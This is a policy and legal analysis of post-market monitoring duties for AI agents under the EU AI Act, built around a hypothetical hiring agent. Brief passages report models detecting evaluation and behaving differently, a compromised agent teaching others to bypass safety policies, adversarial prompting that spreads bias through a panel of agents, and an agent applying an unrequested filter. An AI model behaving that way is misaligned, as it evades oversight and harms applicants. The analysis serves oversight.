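# Post-market monitoring of AI agents: what regulation requires and whether it can be done

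## What post-market monitoring means and why AI agents complicate it

Post-market monitoring is what a product's maker does after the sale to learn how the product behaves in use and to fix problems. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, defines the term in Article 3(25). The definition covers all activities by which providers "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" they have put on the market, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider that archives log entries without checking whether they call for a correction is therefore not monitoring in the Act's sense.

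Despite the similar name, market surveillance is the job of public authorities, who check products from outside the company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a wider term, post-deployment monitoring. NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any measurement of a system in operation and treats who should do the measuring as an open question. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring.

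### Origins in product law

Post-market monitoring is much older than AI regulation. An EU directive of 1990 on active implantable devices (e.g. pacemakers) required manufacturers to run a "Post-Marketing Surveillance" system, according to NB-MED's *Post-Marketing Surveillance (PMS)* (2015), a recommendation from a forum of European device certifiers. *Council Directive 92/59/EEC* (1992) imposed a similar duty on producers of consumer goods in general. They had to stay informed of risks, for example by testing samples of goods already on sale and investigating complaints, and had to withdraw a product where necessary. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to systematically review experience from the "post-production phase" and make any necessary corrections.

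The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring takes almost all its wording from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the current law on medical devices. It omits that law's references to a systematic procedure, "proactive" collection and cooperation with importers and distributors. The Act's operative rule, the European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, restores part of this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system (one that the Act regulates most strictly because of its use) to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's own requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, whereas device makers must gather data on quality, performance and safety.

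Product law of this kind developed for goods made in series. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2008), the template for EU product legislation, requires manufacturers to mark their products with a type, batch or serial number and, where the risk warrants it, to test samples of what they have sold. Testing a sample gives information about the rest of the batch because the units are alike and, apart from wear, stay alike. Neither can be assumed of AI agents, and many of the difficulties described below arise from this.

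### The cycle of assessment and correction

The 2008 decision also sets out the order of a manufacturer's duties, including monitoring. Before selling a product, the manufacturer draws up technical documentation, checks that the product meets the legal requirements (a "conformity assessment") and signs a declaration. Afterwards it tests samples and investigates complaints. If it has reason to believe that a product does not conform, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and inform the authorities if the product presents a risk. The AI Act follows the same order, and a provider may have to repeat the process after a "substantial modification", a sufficiently important change that the first assessment did not foresee.

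Some of these terms change meaning slightly when the product is software. Recall under the AI Act includes disabling the use of a system, which the provider of an online agent can do remotely. Corrective action is harder. The Act does not define it, but in the medical device regulation it means eliminating the cause of an actual or potential problem, which requires the provider to find the cause first.

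Monitoring complements testing before release. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, explain that testing alone falls short because controlled settings cannot reproduce the variety of real use and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

Post-market monitoring also differs from human oversight of single actions, which the Act requires separately in Article 14. A recruiter who reads a draft rejection and stops it is overseeing the system, while an analyst who compares three months of rejections by age group is monitoring it. The recruiter can catch a bad letter but will not see a pattern that only emerges across thousands of letters. By the time the analyst finds that pattern, the employer has already turned those applicants away.

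### One hiring agent, two regulated objects

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, while an AI system is the working product that turns inputs into rankings, recommendations or decisions.

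A hypothetical hiring agent illustrates the roles. A software company sells it to 40 employers, who use it to rank applicants, book interviews and draft rejections. They put 20,000 applications a week through it, an average of 500 each. The agent keeps notes between sessions, such as what a recruiter has asked for and whom the recruiter chose. The software company did not train the agent's language model but pays another company for access to it.

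Here the software company is the provider of the system, each employer is a deployer, and the model's developer is the provider of the model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such an agent creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model's provider has one set of duties, the system's provider has another, and the deployer has further duties. In practice, the software company is responsible for monitoring the agent but cannot look inside the model on which most of the agent's judgement depends, while the model's developer may know nothing about who gets an interview.

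Suppose the agent treats applicants of all ages alike when the provider assesses it, but over the following months its rankings slowly shift against older applicants, without anyone ordering the change or any error message appearing. If a fifth of applicants are over 50, and the agent's shortlisting rate for them falls from 20% to 18%, an average employer shortlists 18 older people a week instead of 20. Chance alone often produces a weekly difference of that size. Across all 40 employers, the number falls from 800 to 720, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Only the provider can add up these figures, and only if it receives the employers' data and the data include some indication of age.

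A lawsuit alleges a similar failure. Workday, whose screening software many large American companies use, must face claims that the software weeded out job applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The lawsuit alleges discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. These are allegations, but they illustrate how a fault in one supplier's product could affect applicants at many companies. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across employers. Applicants rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but those rejected by a biased agent may well be rejected for the same reason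 at other firms that use it.

### What makes an agent different

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues argue that agents still meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and they identify five features that set agents apart.

An agent plans its own work. The hiring agent breaks the task of filling a vacancy into steps and chooses their order, so it can handle two similar vacancies differently. It also uses tools, querying the applicant database, the calendar and the email account. Nannini and colleagues regard this tool use as the critical difference from a language model on its own. The agent carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, although designs range from confirmation of every action to full autonomy. Its actions affect outside systems, so switching it off will not recall a rejection it has already sent. It adjusts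 to feedback, and when something fails it may retry a step, change its approach or hand the matter to a person.

The monitor therefore has to check more than the finished output. Someone who looks only at the final ranking will not learn that the agent dropped half the applicants in its first database query, perhaps by applying a limit on graduation year that nobody requested. Adjustment to feedback causes a deeper problem because it makes it harder to distinguish an agent that is working normally from one that has changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

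### Four sources of change

An agent's behaviour can change after the sale because of its stored memory, retraining, an update by the model's supplier, or a change in its environment. Any of these could make the hiring agent discriminate against older applicants. They differ in who makes the change and whether the provider gets notice of it.

When memory is the source, the model stays the same, but the text that the agent retrieves and gives it changes. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) presents a hiring assistant that turns a recruiter's observed activity over many sessions into written procedures. The paper identifies separating recorded observations from inferred preferences as a particular challenge. If a recruiter picks three candidates who happen to be young, the choice is an observation, but a note that the recruiter "prefers early-career candidates" is an inference and may be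 false. Repeated summarising can make such an inference look like an established fact. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this gradual departure from the truth memory drift. It estimates drift by converting the current memory and a true reference record into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them, which requires somebody to have kept a true record.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory changes an agent's decisions by running six models with three memory systems through 100 exchanges each. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions, on average, to include a prejudiced anecdote or assumption. Every 20 exchanges, the agent scored matched scenarios that varied only one attribute, such as age or race, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers measured bias as the standard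 deviation of the groups' average scores, so zero means equal treatment. With a memory system called Mem0, bias in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 had risen by 5.65 points after 80 exchanges, while in Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 0.72. Closed models generally stayed fairly stable, and the larger open-weight models drifted more. Injected remarks about age led to severe discrimination against older people, although they often reduced other biases.

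The researchers planted the prejudice themselves, and the everyday questions came from a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, not from recruiting work. The experiment therefore shows that memory can carry this kind of shift, but gives little idea of how often it would in ordinary hiring. The effect also extends to actions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the tool calls agents made with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories. Biased memories degraded the calls in every model tested, even when they made up a small fraction of what the agent retrieved, while neutral memories had little effect. If each of the 40 employers has its own memory store, the provider of the hiring agent arguably has 40 different agents to monitor, and a sample from one employer is weak evidence about the others.

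Retraining is a more familiar source, and the legislators plainly had it in mind. Recital 155 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies monitoring partly by the risks of systems that continue to "learn" after the sale. The hiring agent's provider might retrain a ranking component every quarter on recruiters' choices. If recruiters interviewed few older people, the new version would rank older people lower, recruiters would see fewer of them, and the next quarter's data would be more lopsided. But the provider starts each round of retraining itself, so it knows the date and can compare the old and new versions before release.

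When a supplier updates its model, the provider may learn little beyond the date. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, identical except for their names, and asked whether each candidate should advance to a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured names typical of white Americans by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured names typical of Black Americans by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. A provider that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have reversed the direction of its product's bias without changing its own code.

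Gao and colleagues measured race and gender, but held age constant. *BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten models slightly favoured older workers when they responded to general statements about whether organisations gain more from hiring younger or older people. These responses are poor evidence of how a model ranks real CVs, but they make it quite plausible that the hiring agent would pass an age test before the sale. If the agent passes with one model, it may still fail with that model's successor.

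The environment can also change while the agent and its model stay the same. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality. If younger applicants switch to a writing tool that the agent's model favours and older applicants do not, the gap between them widens even though the agent has not changed. Some changes of this type are very hard to detect. *GLOVE* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop where the instruction to find a "warm color" at first meant yellow and later meant red. The interface stayed the same, so the agent could detect the change only from feedback on its choices. A hiring agent would face a similar problem if an employer redefined "years of experience" in its applicant database from a whole career to the current job.

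All four sources can have the same effect on the shortlists, but each needs a different correction, and removing the original cause may not be enough. In the experiments in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent with an adversarial prompt spread ethnic bias through a panel of hiring agents, and the bias persisted after the researchers removed the prompt. The hiring agent's provider could face a similar problem if it reversed a faulty model update but kept the notes the agent wrote while using it.

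## Working out which duties apply to an agent

Whether the hiring agent's provider has a legal duty to look for such changes depends on the agent, the companies involved and the date. A provider can check these questions in order: what the agent does, who counts as its provider and deployer, whether the use is high-risk, whether separate duties apply to the underlying model, and which countries and sectors are involved. A mistake at one step affects the later ones. For example, a company that wrongly concludes it is a deployer will never write a monitoring plan, because Article 72 applies only to providers.

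### What the agent does

The AI Act applies to agents, although "agent" is not a legal category in the Act. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission confirms that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents, but describes its thinking on them as "only preliminary at this stage".

The word "agentic" entered the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of technology an outside assessment body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but it places no duty on anyone who builds an agent.

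A provider therefore gains nothing by avoiding the word "agent", and no particular degree of autonomy brings a product under stricter rules. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the domain it works in, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the hiring agent, the list would include reading CVs, querying the applicant database, ranking candidates, reserving calendar slots, sending emails and storing notes about recruiters. Most of these are ordinary office tasks, but ranking candidates makes the agent high-risk.

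### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employers are deployers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amended Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, so a Californian company with one customer in Lyon is a provider. Deployers have a smaller monitoring duty under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring how the system operates and pass relevant information back to the provider.

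These roles can change after the sale. Article 25(1) gives three ways in which a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's obligations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

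An employer could become a provider of the hiring agent by offering it to its subsidiaries under its own brand, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently. It could also become one by retraining the ranking component on its own past hires.

The software company then stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Union's amending regulation, the company must still cooperate with the new provider. It must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The new provider must monitor its own version of the agent, and will probably have too little data to do this easily because it sees only one employer's applications. A small shift against older applicants could take a long time to show.

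The developer of the language model has obligations too. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. Since the Digital Omnibus, a breach of Article 25(2) or 25(4) can lead to a fine, which gives the software company some leverage over a much larger supplier.

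### Whether the use is high-risk

A system can become high-risk by two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Many medical devices are examples. The use route, in Article 6(2), covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, across eight areas that include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Either route is enough on its own, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

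The main guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission is scheduled to adopt a final version at the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will influence how national authorities approach borderline cases.

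The hiring agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's draft includes the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can overrule it. The Commission treats this tool as high-risk because recruiters use the rankings as a primary input. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that do little to influence a decision, an exemption the Commission calls a filter. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for would qualify, but scoring the applicants would not. The provider itself assesses whether the system is exempt, and must document that assessment and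 register the system in an EU database.

No system that profiles people can use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. Ranking job applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, so the hiring agent's provider is very unlikely to be able to use the filter.

Dividing the agent into parts would not help either. Suppose the provider sold a document sorter, a scoring tool and a calendar assistant as separate modules, and claimed the exemption for the sorter and the calendar assistant. The Commission's draft would treat the combination as one system if its joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The draft expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The calendar assistant could remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does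 not affect the assessment of individuals.

The provider therefore has to monitor the whole chain, including the first database query, and not only the component that produces the score. The draft is less clear about suppliers of small components. One paragraph limits the rule to linked actions with a shared high-risk purpose. Another makes the filter unavailable to systems that form part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that limit. Read on its own, the second paragraph could deny the filter to a document converter because other companies' agents use it, so the converter's maker would have good reason to want that paragraph corrected.

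### A general agent put to a high-risk use

Suppose a vendor sells a general office agent that reads email, edits documents and fills in spreadsheets. An employer gives it 300 CVs and asks for the best ten. Who must monitor the agent depends largely on how the vendor described it.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's draft, a vendor that presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be taken to intend those uses too. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or advertising promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this is in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems and "may set a high bar", and notes that many vendors mention recruitment in their marketing.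 On this reading, such a vendor was the provider of a high-risk system from the start and must monitor it under Article 72.

If a vendor has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, however, an employer that uses the agent for recruitment may have changed the agent's intended purpose and become the provider. The employer would then have to assess the agent, write a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, possibly without much help from the vendor. Article 25(2) releases an initial provider from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) might still require a written agreement, but a vendor that forbids the use has little reason to sign one.

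This allocation is defensible, because a vendor that never tested its agent on recruitment, and said so, should not be held responsible if an employer ignores the warning. But the employer cannot inspect the agent well enough to carry out its new duties, so in practice it will have to stop using the agent for recruitment or buy a product made for hiring.

It is also unsettled whether typing a request changes the intended purpose. The employer has altered neither the software nor the vendor's documents, and the Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for use outside the intended purpose. But a general agent can rank applicants without being altered, so if instructions never counted, the third part of Article 25(1) would rarely apply to general agents, which seem an obvious case for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and until they are published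 an employer would be unwise to assume that it remains only a deployer.

### The underlying model, the supervisor and the sector

General-purpose models have their own rules, and the most capable ones are subject to extra safety duties, covered in a later section. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

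Which authority supervises an agent depends on whether the same company or group developed both the agent and the general-purpose model it is built on. If so, the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, exclusive competence over the agent, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The hiring agent's provider buys its model from another company, so a national market surveillance authority supervises the agent. A rival hiring agent from the model's developer could come under the AI Office.

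The monitoring duty applies differently in some sectors. Makers of medical devices may build the Act's requirements into the monitoring system they already run, and financial institutions have a similar option for certain high-risk systems. Machinery is no longer covered by the main regime. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, including those on monitoring and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

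### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The main dates are now as follows.

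| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions of harmful practices, which cover all AI systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including transparency duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and voluntary template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
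| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents, kept their original application date and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in part, sets that as the general date and then lists exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions them.

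However, they have almost nothing to apply to yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in Section 1, which has been postponed. Article 72 also requires the provider to evaluate compliance with the requirements in Section 2, which do not yet apply. Nor does Section 3, which contains deployers' duty to pass on information. The better reading is therefore that the hiring agent's provider must have its monitoring running by 2 December 2027.

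The legislators seem to have read it the same way. A recital to the European Union's amending regulation lists Articles 72 and 73 among the rules that machinery law must reflect by August 2028, and explains that this date was aligned with the start of the relevant high-risk rules. The uses in Annex III are already public, so a provider can tell today that its product is listed, but if the monitoring duty applied now, the provider would have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet bind it. For a product with long lead times, whether the duty applies now or later makes little practical difference, because a provider that starts collecting data on the day the duty begins will have no earlier record to compare it with.

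### Agents already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

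The Digital Omnibus explains that the decisive date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the market. If the software company sold its hiring agent to one employer in 2026, it could keep selling it in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties, including Article 72, as long as the design stayed the same. A competitor that brought an identical agent to market in January 2028 would have to comply in full.

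The cut-off date is somewhat unclear because Article 111 refers to the date of application of Chapter III, but different sections of that chapter apply from different dates. The recital's stated purpose is to protect systems sold before the relevant provisions apply, which suggests cut-off dates of 2 December 2027 for hiring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A larger difficulty is that agents change often. The recital on existing systems was plainly written for units of a product, whereas the hiring agent is an online service that its provider can change for all 40 employers overnight. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, a test that a later section examines. If the model's developer withdraws the old model, the software company must switch to a new one and may lose its protection because of another company's decision. The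 rule also gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design alone, since a thorough repair could make the whole Act apply.

### Agents that escape Article 72

Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to most customer-service and coding agents. The table shows how the test applies to the hiring agent and three other invented products.

| Agent | Likely position under the AI Act | Article 72 | What could change the answer |
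|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent: ranks applicants, books interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a) | Yes, in practice from 2 December 2027 | An unchanged design already on the market before that date |
| Shopping assistant: compares goods, places orders, arranges refunds | Not high-risk; transparency duties | No | Assessing whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments |
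| Coding agent: writes, tests and deploys software | Usually not high-risk; transparency duties may apply | No | Sale as a safety component for running an electricity network, or use to evaluate employees |
| Clinical agent: reads patient records and proposes a diagnosis | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment | Yes, in practice from 2 August 2028 | Restriction to administrative work, such as booking appointments |

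Agents outside Article 72 are still subject to other legal duties. The prohibitions on harmful manipulation apply to all of them. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic content. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. Nannini and colleagues add that data protection law covers the customer records that a service agent handles, and that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can apply if a coding agent's output becomes part of such a product. None of these rules creates a general duty to monitor an agent's behaviour over its lifetime.

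In its draft, the European Commission defends a narrow list as a way to target significant risks without burdening most AI systems, even in sensitive areas. When preparing the original proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A list of uses is also predictable, because a company can usually tell before launch whether it is building a recruitment tool, but it cannot easily tell how much harm an open-ended product will do. A full monitoring system for a shop's refund assistant would be expensive for a small company, and it would prevent errors that customers can generally report and reverse.

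The counterargument is that an agent can do serious damage in a domain that Annex III doesn't cover. A coding agent with access to a live database can delete it, and the vendor may have classified the agent without considering whether the database would belong to a hospital or a bakery. According to Nannini and colleagues, legal scholars have argued that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that these assumptions hold less well when systems adapt and act through chains of tools. The Commission can add uses to Annex III and must review the list every year, but this addresses new kinds of use, not gradual changes in a single agent.

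The boundary itself is also a weakness, because an agent's classification depends on the use its provider intends. If customers begin ranking applicants with a general office agent, only some observation of actual use would reveal it, and Article 72 does not require the vendor to look. A lighter duty to check broadly what customers use a general agent for would address this, but the vendor would have to examine data that many customers would prefer to keep private. The present boundary seems reasonable for the shopping assistant, but it is much harder to defend for a coding agent that can change live systems without approval.

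### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, no general federal statute requires private companies to monitor AI agents after sale, and NIST's frameworks are voluntary. Federal agencies, however, are bound by Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them continuously and provide human oversight. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the hiring agent's provider directly, but an agency that bought the agent would need the provider's cooperation and could require it by contract.

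State and local laws differ considerably. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment if it has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to give notice when they use AI. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, which in practice means yearly audits. Colorado's 2024 AI act went further and included annual reviews of high-risk systems for discrimination. The legislature then postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rework it, so a provider needs to check the current text before planning around it. A presidential order of December 2025 also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State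 laws on frontier models are covered later.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in recruitment, and requires operators to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. It can apply to foreign companies whose systems affect the Korean market. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

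Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, specifically addresses agents, but compliance is voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, name the people accountable for it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. This advice applies even to shopping assistants and coding agents that Article 72 does not cover in Europe.

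## Writing the monitoring plan

A provider covered by Article 72 needs a written monitoring plan before its agent goes on sale. The hiring agent's provider must have one by 2 December 2027, and the law leaves nearly all of the plan's content to the provider. The Commission has not yet issued its template, and most of the technical standards are late, so the provider has to start from the wording of Article 72.

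### What Article 72 requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 requires a monitoring system "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the product. The provider's size is not part of this test, so a company with ten employees has to watch for the same harms as a large company selling the same agent. Article 17, on quality management, does allow small companies simpler procedures, as long as the procedures remain rigorous enough.

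How often the provider should check depends partly on the technology. A program that sorts CVs by a fixed formula works the same way in December as in January, so an annual check may be enough. The hiring agent writes new notes every day and depends on a model that another company can replace, so a provider that checks only once a year could miss eleven months of unfair rankings.

A complaints inbox alone does not meet the duty in paragraph 2 to collect data "actively and systematically", because neither a rejected applicant nor a single recruiter can see a pattern across employers. Systematic collection presumably means measuring the same things in the same way at regular intervals, including in months when nothing goes wrong, which provide a baseline.

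The data may come from deployers or from other sources, such as the provider's own tests, but the provider has to find a source. If an employer refuses to share its interview results, the provider has to get the information another way or change the contract. Sensitive operational data from law-enforcement deployers is exempt, so a provider that sells to the police will have to monitor with less information.

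Monitoring must continue throughout the system's lifetime, a term the Act does not define. The sensible reading is that the lifetime lasts as long as anyone uses the agent. If the provider stopped selling the hiring agent in 2030 and five employers kept their subscriptions, it would still have to monitor the agent's use by those five. Monitoring would also be harder, because the provider would have only 2,500 applications a week to analyse instead of 20,000.

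The provider must be able to evaluate "continuous compliance" with all the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, so the plan needs a measurement for each requirement where compliance can change in use, including those on logs, information for deployers and cybersecurity. Human oversight can change a good deal after the sale. The provider may have shown beforehand that recruiters were able to overrule the agent's rankings, but if six months later they accept 99% of rankings within seconds, they are not really overseeing the agent.

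*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the conformity assessment as setting a baseline against which monitoring tracks continued compliance. In one of its examples, a provider retrains a hospital triage system overnight for about a month after a disease outbreak. The system's accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to clinicians, some of whom stop trusting it. A monitoring plan that tracked only accuracy would have missed this problem.

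The duty to look for age bias follows indirectly from the rules in Section 2 on risks to fundamental rights (Article 9), examining data for bias (Article 10) and feedback loops in systems that keep learning (Article 15). No article in that section directly requires a system to treat age groups alike. A provider that listed the article headings in a table with one measurement for each could therefore leave out the shortlisting rate of older applicants, which is probably the most important figure for a hiring agent.

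Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For the hiring agent, these include the AI tools applicants use to write their CVs, any chatbot an employer uses to interview candidates before the agent ranks them, and any assistant a candidate uses to answer the agent's emails. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers attacked deployed agents and one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. The provider cannot inspect other companies' systems, but it can measure their effects on its own product, for example by comparing shortlists at employers that use an interview chatbot with those at employers that do not.

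Paragraph 3 makes the plan part of the technical documentation, the file in which the provider records how its system meets the law. The provider must write this file before the first sale and keep it up to date, so it has to decide what to monitor before any problem occurs. The provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. Annex VI requires it to verify that its monitoring is consistent with its documentation, but no outside body has to approve the plan. A weak plan may therefore go unnoticed until an authority asks for it, perhaps after harm has occurred.

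### The link to risk management and quality management

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are and adopt measures against them. It must also evaluate further risks using the data from post-market monitoring. The provider therefore uses its risk assessment to decide what to measure, then corrects the assessment based on the results.

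Suppose the provider lists the risk that the agent will infer from a recruiter's choices that the recruiter prefers young candidates. It rates this as unlikely because a filter should stop the agent from saving that preference in its notes, and it plans to check by reading 200 notes a month. If 12 of the 200 record a preference for young candidates, the rating was wrong. The provider should revise the rating and repair the filter, even if it has not yet found an applicant who lost an interview as a result.

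The provider can use the same reasoning to choose measurements. For each risk it has reduced or accepted but not eliminated, it can ask what it would expect to see if its judgement were wrong, and measure that. Nannini and colleagues add that risk management for agents must account for autonomy, including which actions the agent carries out alone. Rejections, which the provider cannot recall, therefore deserve earlier and closer checks than interview bookings.

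Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that a company follows to comply with the law. "Quality" here means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers, as the standards expert Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The system must include the Article 72 monitoring system, along with risk management, incident reporting and a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. The monitoring plan should therefore name a person responsible for each measurement and specify what that person must do if the result is bad.

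### What happened to the official template

The original Act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, which is binding secondary law, by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of its required elements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and in its FAQ it gave the reason as "giving businesses more flexibility". The deadline passed while the Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal.

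The Digital Omnibus, as adopted in July 2026, instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Because the template is guidance, a provider may ignore it, but must still collect and analyse the data because the amendment did not change paragraphs 1 and 2.

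There is a good case for this flexibility. A binding form would have to suit a hiring agent, an exam-marking program and a system that controls a gas network, so it would either be too general to be useful or contain many questions that did not apply. The Commission would also need a new legal act to change the form, and methods for monitoring agents are developing quickly.

But with the binding list of elements, providers would have known how much monitoring is enough, which is probably what worries them most. Without it, authorities in two member states could reach different conclusions about the same plan. Ferrario recommends standardised reporting that allows comparison between deployments and over time. If each provider chooses its own measurements, an employer deciding between two hiring agents cannot compare their records. Providers also have few published examples to copy. Nannini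 and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

The uncertainty is made worse because the guidance is due only three months before the rules for hiring systems start to apply. A provider can rewrite a document in that time, but if the template recommends a year of baseline figures, a provider that has not already been collecting them will not have them in time.

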